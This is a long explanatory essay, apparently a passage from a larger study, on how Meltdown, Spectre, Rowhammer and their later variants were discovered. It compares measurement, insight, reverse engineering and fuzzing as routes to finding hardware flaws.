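If the necessary groundwork existed only from 2013, the three projects could have started at any time in about five years, and the chance of all three starting within six months of one another rises to roughly one in 36. Even that figure is too low, because the groundwork was still growing and more people were joining the field every year. Researchers in this field also often pursued the same ideas independently. Fogh counts four such overlaps with Gruss alone before Meltdown, on Rowhammer, cache timing, memory chips and the kernel's location. He thinks this happened because academics document their results well, so everyone starts from the same knowledge and sees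 the same gaps.

Shared groundwork explains Fogh's case best, and it explains much of Horn's, since the second form of Spectre built directly on published work on the branch predictor. It explains less of Kocher's. His argument rested on fault attacks from the 1990s and on the fact that processors leak through side channels, both long known to specialists. Yarom's technique helped Kocher's group demonstrate the attack, but someone with Hamburg's question and Kocher's background could have predicted it around 2005. It may have been a coincidence that nobody did so until a few months before Horn.

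### Why it took two decades

Meltdown affects nearly every Intel processor made since 1995, and some of the ideas behind it were known around that time. Wei-Ming Hu wrote about covert channels through shared caches in 1992. In 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell published a study of the pitfalls of Intel's processor architecture for secure systems. According to Hackaday, after the disclosure Trammell Hudson found a paper from the early 1990s with a warning about fetching data into the cache across the boundary between privileged and ordinary programs.

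These authors had warned that caches could leak information, but Meltdown also required someone to show that a program could measure the effect accurately enough to recover data. *Some thoughts on Spectre and Meltdown*, a blog post apparently by Colin Percival, whose 2005 paper Fogh counts as part of the foundation, starts the story in late 2004. If good measurements were the bottleneck, waiting for them accounts for about half the delay.

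The other half probably has more to do with how few people were looking. In the interview *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* (2018), Fogh says that around 2000 ordinary software had so many security flaws that there was little reason to spend months on a processor whose workings nobody outside the company could see. The work also paid badly. Most bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, were about $1,000, and a researcher could easily find nothing. That left universities, hobbyists and a few consultants. At the National Academies workshop, Kocher blamed the same division of expertise that he thought had hidden the power leaks in smartcards.

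The designers' idea of a fault made things worse, because speculative execution worked as they intended and programs always ended up with the right answer. Cyberus Technology's *Meltdown* attributes the problem to how the parts of the processor work together, not to any single part. Kocher went further at a conference in April 2018. According to TechTarget's *Paul Kocher weighs in on Spectre flaws, vulnerability disclosure* (2018), he said that anyone who builds a fast processor the way the textbooks recommend will end up with an insecure one.

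Researchers also strongly believed that there was nothing to find. Gruss and Fogh talked themselves out of Meltdown in August 2016, reasoning that others would already have found it. Schwarz rejected it in November, Horn thought it unlikely the next spring, and both Prescher and the Graz team doubted their own results. Each treated everyone else's silence as evidence. That would be sound reasoning if many capable people had searched and found nothing, but hardly anyone had searched. Worse, the argument seems more convincing the bigger the supposed flaw is, so it most discouraged people from pursuing the most serious flaws.

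Horn, Fogh and Kocher each overcame this belief in a different way. Horn came across the leak while checking something else and followed it step by step. Fogh had a friend who thought the idea was worth trying. Kocher was answering a direct question about whether a risk existed, so he couldn't rule one out just because others hadn't mentioned it.

### Later members of the family

After January 2018 researchers no longer held this belief, and they knew which part of the processor to examine. In their 2019 slides Kocher and colleagues describe a Spectre attack as a combination of interchangeable parts: a way to make the processor guess wrongly, a computation that becomes unsafe when the processor guesses wrongly, and a side channel to carry the result out. Each part has several versions, so researchers could work through the possibilities systematically. By November 2018, as Schneier noted,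 one group had found seven more attacks by classifying the known ones and looking for gaps. Kocher compared the original disclosure to "peeling the lid off the can of worms" and had expected further discoveries like these.

Human-led teams have continued to find more attacks in this family. SLAP and FLOP, which target Apple processors, appeared in 2025. Branch Target Reuse and interrupt injection followed in 2026, as did Mior and Skyfall in November of that year.

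Interrupt injection shows that a human team could still find a way past heavily studied defences eight years after Spectre. Since 2018, chipmakers and operating system developers have defended against attacks on the branch predictor by wiping or isolating it, which removes anything an attacker may have planted there. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT pointed out that there is a gap between wiping the predictor and using it, during which other code may run and contaminate it again. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses in your computer's processor* (2026) reports that the gap is only two instructions wide on AMD processors, but that Trujillo and Yan still managed to hit it. In half of their attempts on an AMD machine running a current version of Linux, they copied the file that holds the scrambled system password.

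Interrupt injection is a variant of Spectre, because the leak itself works the same way. Trujillo and Yan reached it by finding a false assumption behind the defences, which is closer to Kocher's reasoning than to working through a table of combinations. MIT News does not explain what first made them doubt the assumption, and it mentions no use of AI. They still had to test real chips, because they couldn't work out by reasoning alone which ones would fail. They tested four generations of Intel and AMD processors, and found that the same protection in the silicon of Intel's newer chips worked on one generation and failed on another.

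## How Rowhammer and its later forms were found

Memory makers knew decades before Rowhammer was found that one memory cell can disturb another. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, trace this knowledge back to the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. Makers controlled disturbance errors by isolating cells better and testing finished chips. Rowhammer is a disturbance error that got past both precautions. Engineers noticed the fault, academics measured it, security researchers turned it into an attack, and others then defeated the protections against it. They did so in different ways, so luck, insight and search each played a part.

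### What the industry knew by 2012

In 2012 Intel filed several patent applications about a problem it called "row hammer". Kim and colleagues mention the applications in a footnote and say their own paper was already under review when the first one became public. Intel's engineers had therefore noticed the fault and begun designing remedies before outsiders published a study of it. One remedy would count how often programs accessed each row and raise a warning when the count was high enough to endanger adjacent rows.

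It is much less clear how engineers first came across the fault. The fullest early account is *The Known Failure Mechanism in DDR3 memory called "Row Hammer"*, written in about 2014 by Barbara Aichinger, a co-founder of the test-equipment maker FuturePlus Systems. She wrote that errors had been turning up in some data centres, and she blamed ordinary software. Programs that share a task often check one place in memory repeatedly to see whether another program has finished, and enough checks in a short time can disturb the neighbouring rows. If she was right, nobody had to look for Rowhammer, because customers' computers were already causing it by accident.

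Some data centres responded by filling each piece of memory with zeros before use, reading it back, and retiring any piece that contained a one. That was a sensible way to treat unreliable memory, and Aichinger's account does not mention an attacker. She also explained that the fault was hard to trace because it does no lasting damage to the cell, so a module that has just corrupted data can pass a memory test afterwards.

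Aichinger's explanation was second-hand, and her company was selling a device to detect the problem. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), the Google researchers who later turned Rowhammer into an attack, could not verify it and thought it lacked detail. Aichinger also dates two of Intel's applications to January 2014, probably because they became public then. Engineers may instead have found Rowhammer during the tests that manufacturers already ran for disturbance errors, which would count as search. Nobody from the industry seems to have published an account of the first sighting, so luck is a plausible but uncertain explanation for this step.

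### A test rig built for a different fault

Onur Mutlu's group at Carnegie Mellon University came to Rowhammer while studying unreliable memory. Since late 2010 it had been investigating faults that appear or get worse as memory cells shrink. In 2011 and 2012 it built a rig to study one of these faults, in which some cells lose their charge too soon. The rig let the researchers directly control the commands a memory module receives. An ordinary computer doesn't allow this, because its memory controller, the circuit between the processor and the memory, determines which commands are sent and in what order.

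Mutlu and three of his students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel, where they finished calibrating the rig and began using it on Rowhammer. Intel was applying for its patents in the same year, and one of the paper's authors worked at Intel Labs, but Mutlu doesn't mention whether anyone there told his group about the problem. If somebody did, the group was lucky to be at Intel with a suitable rig when the subject came up. If not, the group probably found the problem mainly through its experience with flash memory, which is closer to insight.

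The study was a search with a simple test for errors. Kim and colleagues put memory modules in a heated chamber, filled them with known data, accessed the rows repeatedly, and read everything back to see whether any bits had changed. They found errors in 110 of 129 modules, or 85 percent, and the faulty modules came from all three major manufacturers. The oldest faulty module dated from 2010, and every tested module from 2012 or 2013 had errors. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. They also caused errors on normal Intel and AMD computers with a program that needed no special privileges.

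With a success rate that high, testing a single recent module would have been enough to find the effect, much as Loughry could have picked almost any modem. But few people outside the manufacturers had a reason to run such a test, or the equipment to work out what caused the errors.

The group submitted its paper in May 2013 to MICRO, a computer architecture conference, which rejected it. The researchers then tested more chips and strengthened their work on defences. Another conference, ISCA, accepted the paper for 2014, although two of its six reviewers still voted against it. Mutlu says only that these two had "interesting reasons", so we can't tell whether they doubted the result or its importance.

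Kim and colleagues saw that the fault mattered for security. They wrote that "with some engineering effort" their program could probably become an attack that corrupts other programs, crashes the computer or even takes control of it. They left that work for later because their main aim was to understand and prevent the errors.

### Turning a fault into an attack

Seaborn and Dullien learned about Rowhammer from the 2014 paper and took up the task it had left open. They tested 29 laptops of eight models and caused errors in 15. They saw none in the desktops they tried, possibly because those had error-correcting memory, which can repair a changed bit.

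They then wrote two working attacks. One escaped from Native Client, a Google system that confines untrusted programs. The other gave an ordinary Linux program access to all of the machine's memory. The tables that record which memory each program may use are stored in the same memory as everything else, so an error in the right place can remove a program's limits.

Many security researchers already knew that memory errors could help an attacker. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper in which Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel explained how to use random errors to escape from a similar protected environment, the one that runs Java programs. Random errors are hard to use because they can occur anywhere, but Rowhammer errors tend to recur in the same cells, so an attacker can look for a useful one first and exploit it later. After the 2014 paper was published, somebody who knew both subjects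 could combine them, and Seaborn and Dullien had done so by March 2015.

Several people contributed expertise to the attacks. Seaborn chose Native Client as his first target because he worked on it. Dullien thought of a more effective way to cause the errors, and Matthew Dempsky suggested attacking the memory tables. The main step was insight. Like Kocher with timing, they saw how much an attacker could do with an effect that others had already measured. They also needed some trial and error to find vulnerable cells on each laptop.

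The manufacturers hadn't done this. Seaborn and Dullien thought they might have regarded Rowhammer as purely a reliability problem and assumed it was too difficult to exploit. Of the public material the two had seen, only the 2014 paper discussed security. However, the industry had already included two protections against Rowhammer in a new standard for low-power memory. The standard didn't mention Rowhammer by name, but it used the term "victim row".

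An experiment on one laptop shows how easily a tester could have missed the problem. At first, errors appeared within five minutes. After Dullien updated the laptop's firmware, the two researchers thought the problem had gone, but errors returned after almost 40 minutes. They suspected that the update had made the memory refresh more often, which would mean the manufacturer had quietly made the fault harder to trigger without removing it.

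### Reverse engineering and fuzzing

Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh, a family of protections that try to detect rows accessed unusually often and refresh their neighbours before any bits change. The makers advertised their newest DDR4 memory, the generation after the one Seaborn and Dullien tested, as free of Rowhammer, but kept the details of the protection secret. In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tried all the standard attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no errors.

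The researchers then studied how the protections worked. According to VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that led the project, the research took two years. The team used a later version of the rig that Mutlu's group had built to study cells that lose their charge. They varied the commands they sent to a module, observed when errors appeared, and gradually worked out what its protection was doing. The protection could track only a limited number of rows at once, because a complete record would have taken too much extra memory.

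An attack the team had tailored to one module on the rig caused far fewer errors on a normal computer, probably because the computer's memory controller reorders requests. The protections also differed between manufacturers, so analysing every module by hand would have taken too long. The team therefore wrote TRRespass, which VUSec describes as the first Rowhammer fuzzer. It generated random attacks of the general type the analysis had suggested and counted the bits that changed.

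TRRespass ran for more than six hours on each module and caused errors in 13 of the 42. A simplified version succeeded on 5 of 13 phones. The fuzzer worked on modules that nobody had analysed, and it found two good attacks on the module where the hand-made attack had done poorly. Frigo and colleagues warned that the other 29 modules weren't necessarily safe, since more time or a better search strategy might break them.

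Later work supported the warning. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues (2021) caused errors in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested and in 16 of 19 low-power memory chips. They had noticed that every published attack accessed its chosen rows equally often, which made those rows easy for the protections to detect. Less regular attacks might escape detection, but there were far too many to try. The team calculated that, for one simple case, the number of possible attacks has more than 23,000 digits.

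The team's early experiments are unusually good evidence of what blind search can achieve, because they compared three methods on the same 40 modules. TRRespass's original method succeeded on 35 percent of them, random attacks on 37.5 percent, and a mixture of the two on 27.5 percent. Together, the three methods succeeded on only half of the modules. The researchers then experimented on two modules to learn which features of an attack's timing mattered. When they rebuilt the fuzzer to vary those features, it succeeded on every module.

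Complete randomisation worked on 15 modules, only one more than the older method's 14, while knowing what to randomise raised the number to 40. The team learned this from experiments rather than pure reasoning, and they still needed the fuzzer because the successful attacks were too complicated to explore by hand. They also went back to reverse engineering to study the protection on one of the low-power chips that had resisted, and used what they learned to adjust the fuzzer so that it worked there too.

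Reverse engineering could also succeed by itself. Mutlu recalls that in 2021 his group showed how to almost completely reconstruct the protections in every chip it tested, and so bypass them easily. But the work is slow. Jattke and colleagues point out that someone has to repeat it for new devices, because manufacturers tend to change their designs, whereas a fuzzer can move on to the next module straight away.

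Rowhammer suits fuzzing because it is easy to check whether a bit has changed, whereas a processor fuzzer may have trouble recognising a leak. Both Rowhammer fuzzers found variants that bypassed the protections in new ways but still relied on the disturbance that Kim and colleagues had measured in 2014.

### New effects from measurement

By carefully measuring chips, Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed in *RowPress* that a row can disturb its neighbours by staying open for a long time, as well as by opening and closing repeatedly. They tested 164 DDR4 chips and found the effect in chips from all three major manufacturers. Under realistic conditions, keeping a row open reduced the number of accesses needed to cause an error by a factor of ten to a hundred or more, and in extreme cases a single access was enough.

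RowPress is a new kind of fault rather than a variant of Rowhammer. Fewer than 0.013 percent of the cells that failed under RowPress also failed under Rowhammer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac-A-Mole Security Crisis*, temperature affects the two in opposite ways, and Rowhammer is caused by electrons escaping from tiny defects, while RowPress is caused by a row's voltage making the cells next to it leak. The two are still related, because both depend on neighbouring cells sharing the same piece of silicon.

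Yağlıkçı and colleagues were measuring how memory cells behave more than hunting for bugs. They disabled the chips' protections and chose modules without error correction, so that nothing would hide the cells' raw behaviour. They then changed how long a row stayed open and recorded what happened. The fuzzers TRRespass and Blacksmith would have counted a RowPress error as a success, but they varied which rows an attack accessed, how often and in what order, not how long each row stayed open. Even if one of them had produced such an error, someone would still have had to notice that its cause differed from Rowhammer's.

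As in 2012, academics made the first thorough public study of a fault that manufacturers already had on record under another name. Two earlier patents from the memory maker Micron mention the RowPress effect as "RAS Clobber", and Samsung described it as the "Passing Gate Effect" in a paper that appeared while the RowPress study was under review.

*ColumnDisturb* (2025) followed *RowPress* and reports a disturbance that acts through a chip's columns instead of its rows, again based on experiments on real chips. The researchers treat finding unknown disturbance effects as a goal in itself, partly because memory has become more fragile. Chips made between 2018 and 2020 can fail after about a tenth as many accesses as those made in 2012 and 2013.

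### Graphics memory and DDR5

Until *GPUHammer* (2025), nobody had studied whether Rowhammer affects the memory on modern graphics cards, because no test rig for it was openly available. Its researchers instead worked through software on an NVIDIA card, first reverse-engineering how the card arranges data in its memory. They changed only 16 bits per gigabyte, according to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). That was still enough to make an AI model stored on the card less accurate.

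By the spring of 2026, three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had used such errors to take control of the whole computer, much as Seaborn and Dullien had done with ordinary memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) did this even when the computer restricted which parts of main memory the graphics card could reach. All three projects adapted known methods to a target that GPUHammer had already shown to be vulnerable, so their overlap is only weak evidence of independent rediscovery.

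GDDRHammer also raised the number of errors to 758 per gigabyte, but Blacksmith had reached as many as 550,000 on ordinary memory. The GDDRHammer team had tried Blacksmith's non-uniform attacks and found that uniform ones worked better. Lin and colleagues discovered a likely reason by reverse engineering. Graphics chips merge many repeated requests to save time, so a non-uniform attack can become almost uniform before it reaches the memory. Trying more attacks of the same design would probably not have helped.

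Lin and colleagues also worked out when the memory's own protection acts. By allowing for both effects, they caused more than 114,000 errors per gigabyte, about 150 times as many as GDDRHammer had on the same card. Their headline figure of 500 times compares different cards. They found errors on all four models they tested, and took control of a computer even with error correction switched on. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence.

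Researchers have also caused errors in DDR5, the successor to DDR4, despite its built-in error correction. Lin and colleagues describe recent DDR5 attacks as also using uneven access, the central idea of Blacksmith.

| Work | Tested | Errors found in | What led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | 129 modules | 110 | Measurement |
| Seaborn and Dullien, 2015 | 29 laptops | 15 | Insight, from the 2014 results |
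| Frigo and colleagues, 2020 | 42 protected modules | 13 | Reverse engineering, then fuzzing |
| Jattke and colleagues, 2021 | 40 protected modules | 40 | Guided experiments, then fuzzing |
| Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2023 | 164 chips | Chips from all three makers | Measurement |
| *GPUHammer*, 2025 | NVIDIA graphics cards | The RTX A6000 | Reverse engineering |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | Four models of graphics card | All four | Reverse engineering |

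Jongsin Yun, who directs memory research at Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that with enough testing of any DRAM product, "you always find a failure". If so, we can learn little from Rowhammer about how well search works when flaws are rare. The shares in the table also don't show how many computers in use are vulnerable, because the researchers tested whatever hardware they had or could buy. In *Ten Years of Rowhammer*, Gruss, Heckel and Adamsky (2024) call the number of vulnerable computers one of the biggest open questions about Rowhammer, and say that nobody had done a large study of it.

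### Which step was the discovery?

Specialists disagree on when Rowhammer was discovered. VUSec dates it to 2012. Gruss and colleagues date it to 2014, and credit Seaborn and Dullien with the first demonstration of its effect on security, in 2015.

If discovery means noticing an effect and recognising it as a distinct problem, the credit belongs to industry engineers, who had done both by 2012. But there is no public sign that they saw it as a way to attack a computer. They were like the Glasgow pupils who played tunes with their computer's radio noise, except that the engineers knew the effect was harmful and were working to prevent it.

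There is also a case for dating the discovery to 2015, when Seaborn and Dullien gave the first public demonstration of taking over a computer with Rowhammer. However, Kim and colleagues had already predicted such an attack and published a program that caused the errors. Seaborn and Dullien's work was skilful, but a security specialist who had read the 2014 paper would have expected somebody to succeed.

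The 2014 study has the best claim to discovering Rowhammer as a security weakness. It showed that the fault was widespread and that an ordinary program could cause it, and it warned that an attacker might use it to take over a machine. Until then, most security specialists had assumed that reading one piece of memory couldn't change another. The study would have surprised memory engineers much less, though many of them may not have known how common the fault was.

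The public would probably have learned about Rowhammer soon even without the study. Intel's patent applications were public by January 2014 and explained that repeated access to one row could corrupt the next row. That May, Samsung told investors that its new memory dealt with the problem. A security researcher could have started from either source, but Seaborn and Dullien started from the academic paper. Nobody is known to have built an attack from the patent applications alone.

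## Does automated testing of processors find new kinds of leak or only variants?

A Rowhammer fuzzer only has to check for changed bits, but a processor can leak data while the program still produces the right answer. The designer of an automated search must therefore decide beforehand what a leak would look like in the measurements. Researchers have built tools that look for one of three signs: an unexplained difference in running time, a departure from a written statement of what the processor is allowed to reveal, or a disagreement between two runs that should match.

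Automated testing of processors has mostly found variants of known leaks. The clearest of the few exceptions is Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw in AMD processors that leaked data through a mechanism nobody seems to have reported before.

### Random programs on a real chip

The tools all repeat much the same cycle. A generator writes a short program, mostly by picking instructions at random. The tool runs the program on a processor and records something an attacker could also observe, such as how long a step took or which parts of the cache changed. If a check called the test oracle flags the record as suspicious, the tool saves the program for a person to examine; otherwise it discards the program and generates another.

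The number of possible programs is enormous, and most of them reveal no leak. Measurements are also noisy, because other software interrupts the test and the processor changes its speed. The tool therefore has to repeat any promising test many times.

Chip designers can run tests like these before manufacture, on a simulation that shows them every internal signal. Outsiders can test only the finished chip, without seeing those signals. In *SoK*, a review of hardware fuzzers, Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) argue that the tools for finished chips are mostly "attack-driven". They say builders design these tools around known attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, so the tools find variants of those attacks instead of new ways for a processor to fail. The individual searches only partly support this.

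### Osiris and differences in time

Fogh's automated search for covert channels looked for instructions that slow each other down when they run at the same time. *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for finding leaks that don't depend on instructions competing in this way. The tool treats a side channel as three steps. The first puts some part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third runs faster or slower depending on whether it changed. The tool runs each combination of steps with and without the second and compares how long the third takes.

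Even though the team allowed only one instruction per step, one older Intel processor had more than 38 billion combinations, which take nearly five days to test. Osiris reported 68,597 side channels on a newer laptop chip, but nearly all were the same few effects reached through different instructions. Automatic sorting reduced them to 16 groups for people to review. After more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, the team had rediscovered two known side channels and found four new ones.

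The four are not equally new. One comes from the processor's random-number generator, which slows down when several programs use it at once. Other researchers had built a covert channel on a similar generator in 2016 by exhausting its supply of numbers, so specialists already knew this kind of part could leak. Another is a quicker way to reset the vector unit, a circuit that works on many numbers at once. Attackers had already used that unit's start-up delay, so this looks like a variant. The last two involve saving the processor's state and switching between two older arithmetic units. They may be new kinds, but Weber and colleagues don't explain what causes them.

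A leak can also be new without being important. In the weakest of the four, a single measurement gave the right answer only about 75 percent of the time. The random-number channel carried only about 95 bits a second between two virtual machines (simulated computers sharing one real machine) on Amazon's cloud, though existing methods of detecting covert channels missed it.

The project's most useful attack needed a person to find it. Osiris had shown that a certain way of writing to memory also removes data from the cache. The researchers tried this by hand on the kernel's memory, and it didn't work, but they noticed that some seemingly unrelated memory had changed in the cache. They used that effect to locate the kernel on Intel's newest processors, where almost all earlier attacks of this sort had stopped working. None of the automated tests checked for that effect, so finding it was luck,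 although the researchers were already investigating a related one.

### Revizor and the leakage contract

Every processor with a cache responds faster to some requests than to others, so a timing difference alone doesn't show a flaw. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that deals with this by starting from a leakage contract, a statement of what an observer can be expected to learn. For each type of instruction, the contract lists what the instruction may expose and what the processor may do based on a guess.

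To state the test exactly, let C(p, a) be everything the contract allows an observer to learn when program p runs on input a. Let H(p, a, m) be what an observer actually detects on the hardware, where m is the hidden state of its caches and predictors at the start. The processor complies with the contract if the following holds for every program p, every pair of inputs a and b, and every starting state m:

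C(p, a) = C(p, b) ⇒ H(p, a, m) = H(p, b, m)

In words, two inputs that look alike under the contract must also leave identical traces on the hardware. A toy program of two lines shows how a processor can fail:

1. If x is 0, skip line 2.
2. Read item number s from memory.

Suppose x is 0 in two runs, while s is 5 in the first and 90 in the second. Under a strict contract, an observer may learn which items the program reads, and the processor never runs ahead. Both runs skip line 2 and read nothing, so they look alike under the contract. But before x is available, a real processor may predict that line 2 will run. It then fetches item 5 in one run and item 90 in the other, discards the result, and leaves different traces in the cache. Because the contract requires the two runs to look the same, Revizor reports a violation.

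A looser contract can allow for wrong guesses at a choice like the one on line 1. It then lists item 5 for one run and item 90 for the other. Because the lists differ, the condition places no requirement on the hardware for these two inputs, and the same behaviour passes. Researchers can loosen the contract in this way to exclude a leak they already know about and search for others it might hide.

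The condition compares two runs on the hardware rather than the hardware with a simulation, so testers don't need to know how the chip works inside. A single bad pair of inputs proves that a chip breaks the contract, but testing can't prove that it complies, however many pairs pass.

Oleksenko and colleagues used Revizor to test two Intel processors against four contracts in eight setups, for up to 24 hours each. Revizor detected all three known types of speculative leak. It also detected new variants of two forms of Spectre, in which the secret affected how long a division took. One of those variants took more than 20 hours to find, while Murali and colleagues report that Revizor found the standard form of Spectre in under five minutes.

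That figure bears on whether such a search can find only what people already know. The strict contract in the toy example mentions guessing only to rule it out. A researcher in 2010 could have written it without suspecting that speculative execution was dangerous, because cache attacks had been public for years, and a search against it would probably have exposed Spectre. Such a search can therefore find flaws that the contract's author never imagined, but in practice researchers developed these contracts only after Spectre had shown why they were needed.

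In a follow-up, the Revizor team found what it calls two new types of speculative leak. Another project in 2023 used Revizor's method to find divider state sampling, in which a processor's division circuit keeps part of an earlier result and another program can recover it.

### Two runs that should agree

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found Zenbleed with a test that needs no contract. He ran two versions of each random program. One ran normally, so the processor could reorder its work and run ahead. The other contained barriers that made the processor finish each step before it began the next. The second is slower, but both should end with the same results.

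After a wrong guess, AMD's Zen 2 processors sometimes failed to restore a register, one of the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on, and left another program's data there. An attacker could use this to collect passwords and keys as other programs on the same processor core handled them.

Of all the fuzzing results, Zenbleed has the best claim to be a new kind of leak. The stolen data appears as a wrong answer, without the timing or cache traces involved in Spectre. Chipmakers' own verification tools were meant to catch wrong answers. A sceptic could group Zenbleed with the data-sampling attacks of 2019, which also picked up stray data left inside a processor. But those attacks recovered the data from internal buffers through a side channel, whereas Zenbleed comes from a mistake in how the processor undoes a guess.

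In 2026 another team combined this comparison with a view inside the chip. *Fuzzilicon* presents the first fuzzer for finished Intel-type processors that can observe their microcode, the built-in routines that carry out complicated instructions. The researchers reverse-engineered Intel's private system for updating microcode and used a special debugging mode, so the fuzzer could see which routines a program had reached and favour programs that reached new ones. Conference Intel's *Fuzzilicon* (2026), a summary of the team's talk, reports that the project made five new findings on Intel processors and detected forms of Spectre that had previously required manual analysis by experts. The forms of Spectre are variants, but the count of five doesn't show whether any of the other findings is a new kind of leak.

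### Searches that start from known attacks

Claudio Canella and colleagues searched for new attacks without a fuzzer. They arranged the known Spectre and Meltdown attacks in a tree by the cause of each leak, then tested branches that nobody had explored. By November 2018 they had found seven attacks. In the version of their classification published in 2019, they counted six new attacks, two related to Meltdown and four to Spectre. All were variants, because the tree had places only for attacks that worked in one of the two known ways.

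Daniel Moghimi and colleagues automated a similar idea in 2020 with Transynther, which took known Meltdown-type attacks apart and recombined the pieces at random. Murali and colleagues report that it ran for 26 hours in total on three Intel processors and produced 5,100 short programs that leaked data. The main result was one new attack, Medusa, which takes data from a buffer where the processor combines writes to memory. Medusa is also a variant, and Weber and colleagues point out that Transynther was meant to find only variants.

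Canella's group found about as many distinct attacks by hand as most of the automated searches did. A good classification can save a lot of testing because it leaves only a few gaps to check, but it can't help find a leak that fits none of its categories.

### AMD's 2025 flaws

The largest of these searches tested the boundaries that are supposed to keep programs apart. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor so that one random program could act as the victim and another as the attacker. The two could run in separate virtual machines, or one could run in the kernel and the other as ordinary software. The team tested three Intel and three AMD processors in 304 campaigns, which took 88 machine-days and covered almost 30 million programs and more than 20 billion measurements.

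The search found four new leaks, about one every 22 machine-days, and raised only two false alarms. It also detected all six known leaks that the setup could have revealed.

Two of the new leaks were serious, and both affected AMD's Zen 4 design. One let an attacker's virtual machine read memory that another virtual machine had recently used, one bit at a time. The other let an ordinary program recover values the kernel had just written. The researchers told AMD in June 2024, and AMD announced the flaws in July 2025 as Transient Scheduler Attacks, a name that set them apart from earlier families.

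The two minor leaks exposed processor settings that AMD does not regard as sensitive, and AMD decided not to fix the leaks. Intel had already documented one of them on its own chips. Both are variants of a known type of flaw, though an AMD document had described the company's processors as immune to it.

The serious leaks are arguably new kinds. In these leaks, the victim's leftover data changes how long the attacker's own later steps take. Oleksenko and colleagues could use this effect to read another machine's memory, but they still did not know why it happened when they wrote their paper. Kocher, by contrast, predicted how well his timing attack would work before he tried it. Oleksenko and colleagues' result is strong evidence that insight is not essential for finding new kinds of processor leak.

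Still, people chose which conditions to test. Each of the more than twenty test scenarios recreated conditions in which at least one known leak could occur, such as a program trying to use memory without permission. The new leaks were close to old ones and occurred in conditions that researchers had learned from Meltdown to suspect.

The researchers also measured the search's reliability by repeating the successful tests ten times with different random choices. The tool found 85 percent of the violations within an hour, but in 4 percent of the repeats it missed altogether a leak it had already found once. The miss rate for leaks it has never found is unknown and could be much higher, so finding no leaks is only modest evidence that a chip is safe.

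### Does fuzzing work only in small domains?

Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) argue in *µRL* that fuzzing, as researchers currently use it on processors, "only works in small domains". They think Transynther found Medusa because Medusa differed only slightly from known attacks, and that random testing will not find flaws that depend on a rare combination of many instructions.

Osiris could try every combination on one chip because each step was a single instruction. Tol and colleagues' search allowed sequences of ten instructions, and one of their processors accepted 12,598 different instructions. That gives about 10⁴¹ possible sequences, so no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

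They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The learner, a small neural network and not a language model, built each sequence one instruction at a time. It earned a higher reward when the processor did work that was later discarded, and a still higher one when data leaked. Because leaks are rare, the reward for discarded work helps the learner improve from near misses, which a random fuzzer cannot do.

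Tol and colleagues collected 27 days of data from one Intel processor and 20 from another, then simplified and analysed the best sequences by hand. They counted eight new classes of transient-execution mechanism. Three worked on the older processor and seven on the newer, including two that worked on both. One involved arithmetic errors that the processor normally hides from the program, and another involved an instruction that is supposed to make the processor finish earlier work before continuing.

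All eight are new ways to make a processor run instructions that it later discards. The data still escapes through the cache, as in Spectre and Meltdown, so they are better described as variants, although someone who classifies attacks by their trigger could reasonably call them new. The researchers showed that one of them could serve as part of an old attack by using it to read a secret from the kernel's memory. They first had to switch off Linux's protection against Meltdown, so they did not demonstrate a new way into a protected machine.

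The study doesn't show whether learning beats random search, because it didn't run a random fuzzer on the same chips for the same time. One of the eight mechanisms also involves switching between the two old arithmetic units in which Osiris had detected a timing leak four years earlier. The two effects are different, but random testing had already drawn attention to that part of the processor.

Fuzzers have found flaws that no human had reported, most notably Zenbleed and the serious AMD leaks. These successes are compatible with a weaker form of Tol and colleagues' claim. Fuzzing has worked where people first made the domain small, by limiting the length of the programs or by recreating conditions known to be risky. Blacksmith's success with Rowhammer also depended on first learning which features to vary. But a small domain can contain something new. Nobody knew that the conditions in Oleksenko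 and colleagues' tests would let one virtual machine read another's memory, even though researchers had studied similar conditions since 2018.

### Where a variant ends

Whether a find is new sometimes depends on who classifies it. *TREVEX* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes a tool that needs neither a contract nor a simulation of the processor. The tool looks for any data that unexpectedly crosses from one program's setting into another's while the processor is running ahead. The team tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin, found one new attack on AMD processors, and reported another AMD flaw as new.

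AMD and the researchers agreed on what the chip did but disagreed about whether the second flaw was new. The flaw resembled floating-point value injection, a 2021 attack in which an attacker plants a false value in calculations that the processor will later discard. The researchers acknowledged the resemblance but considered the flaw separate because it did not need the extremely small numbers used in the earlier attack. AMD replied that existing descriptions of the 2021 flaw had never required such numbers, so they already covered this one. The TREVEX team also calls the find a variant in its published summary.

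The attack that everyone accepts as new raises a similar problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31628* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the circuit that divides numbers with fractional parts in AMD's first Zen processors can keep partial results from earlier operations. The TREVEX team showed that even a malicious website could exploit this to steal data. AMD considers the practical risk limited, partly because programs seldom use this kind of arithmetic on secrets.

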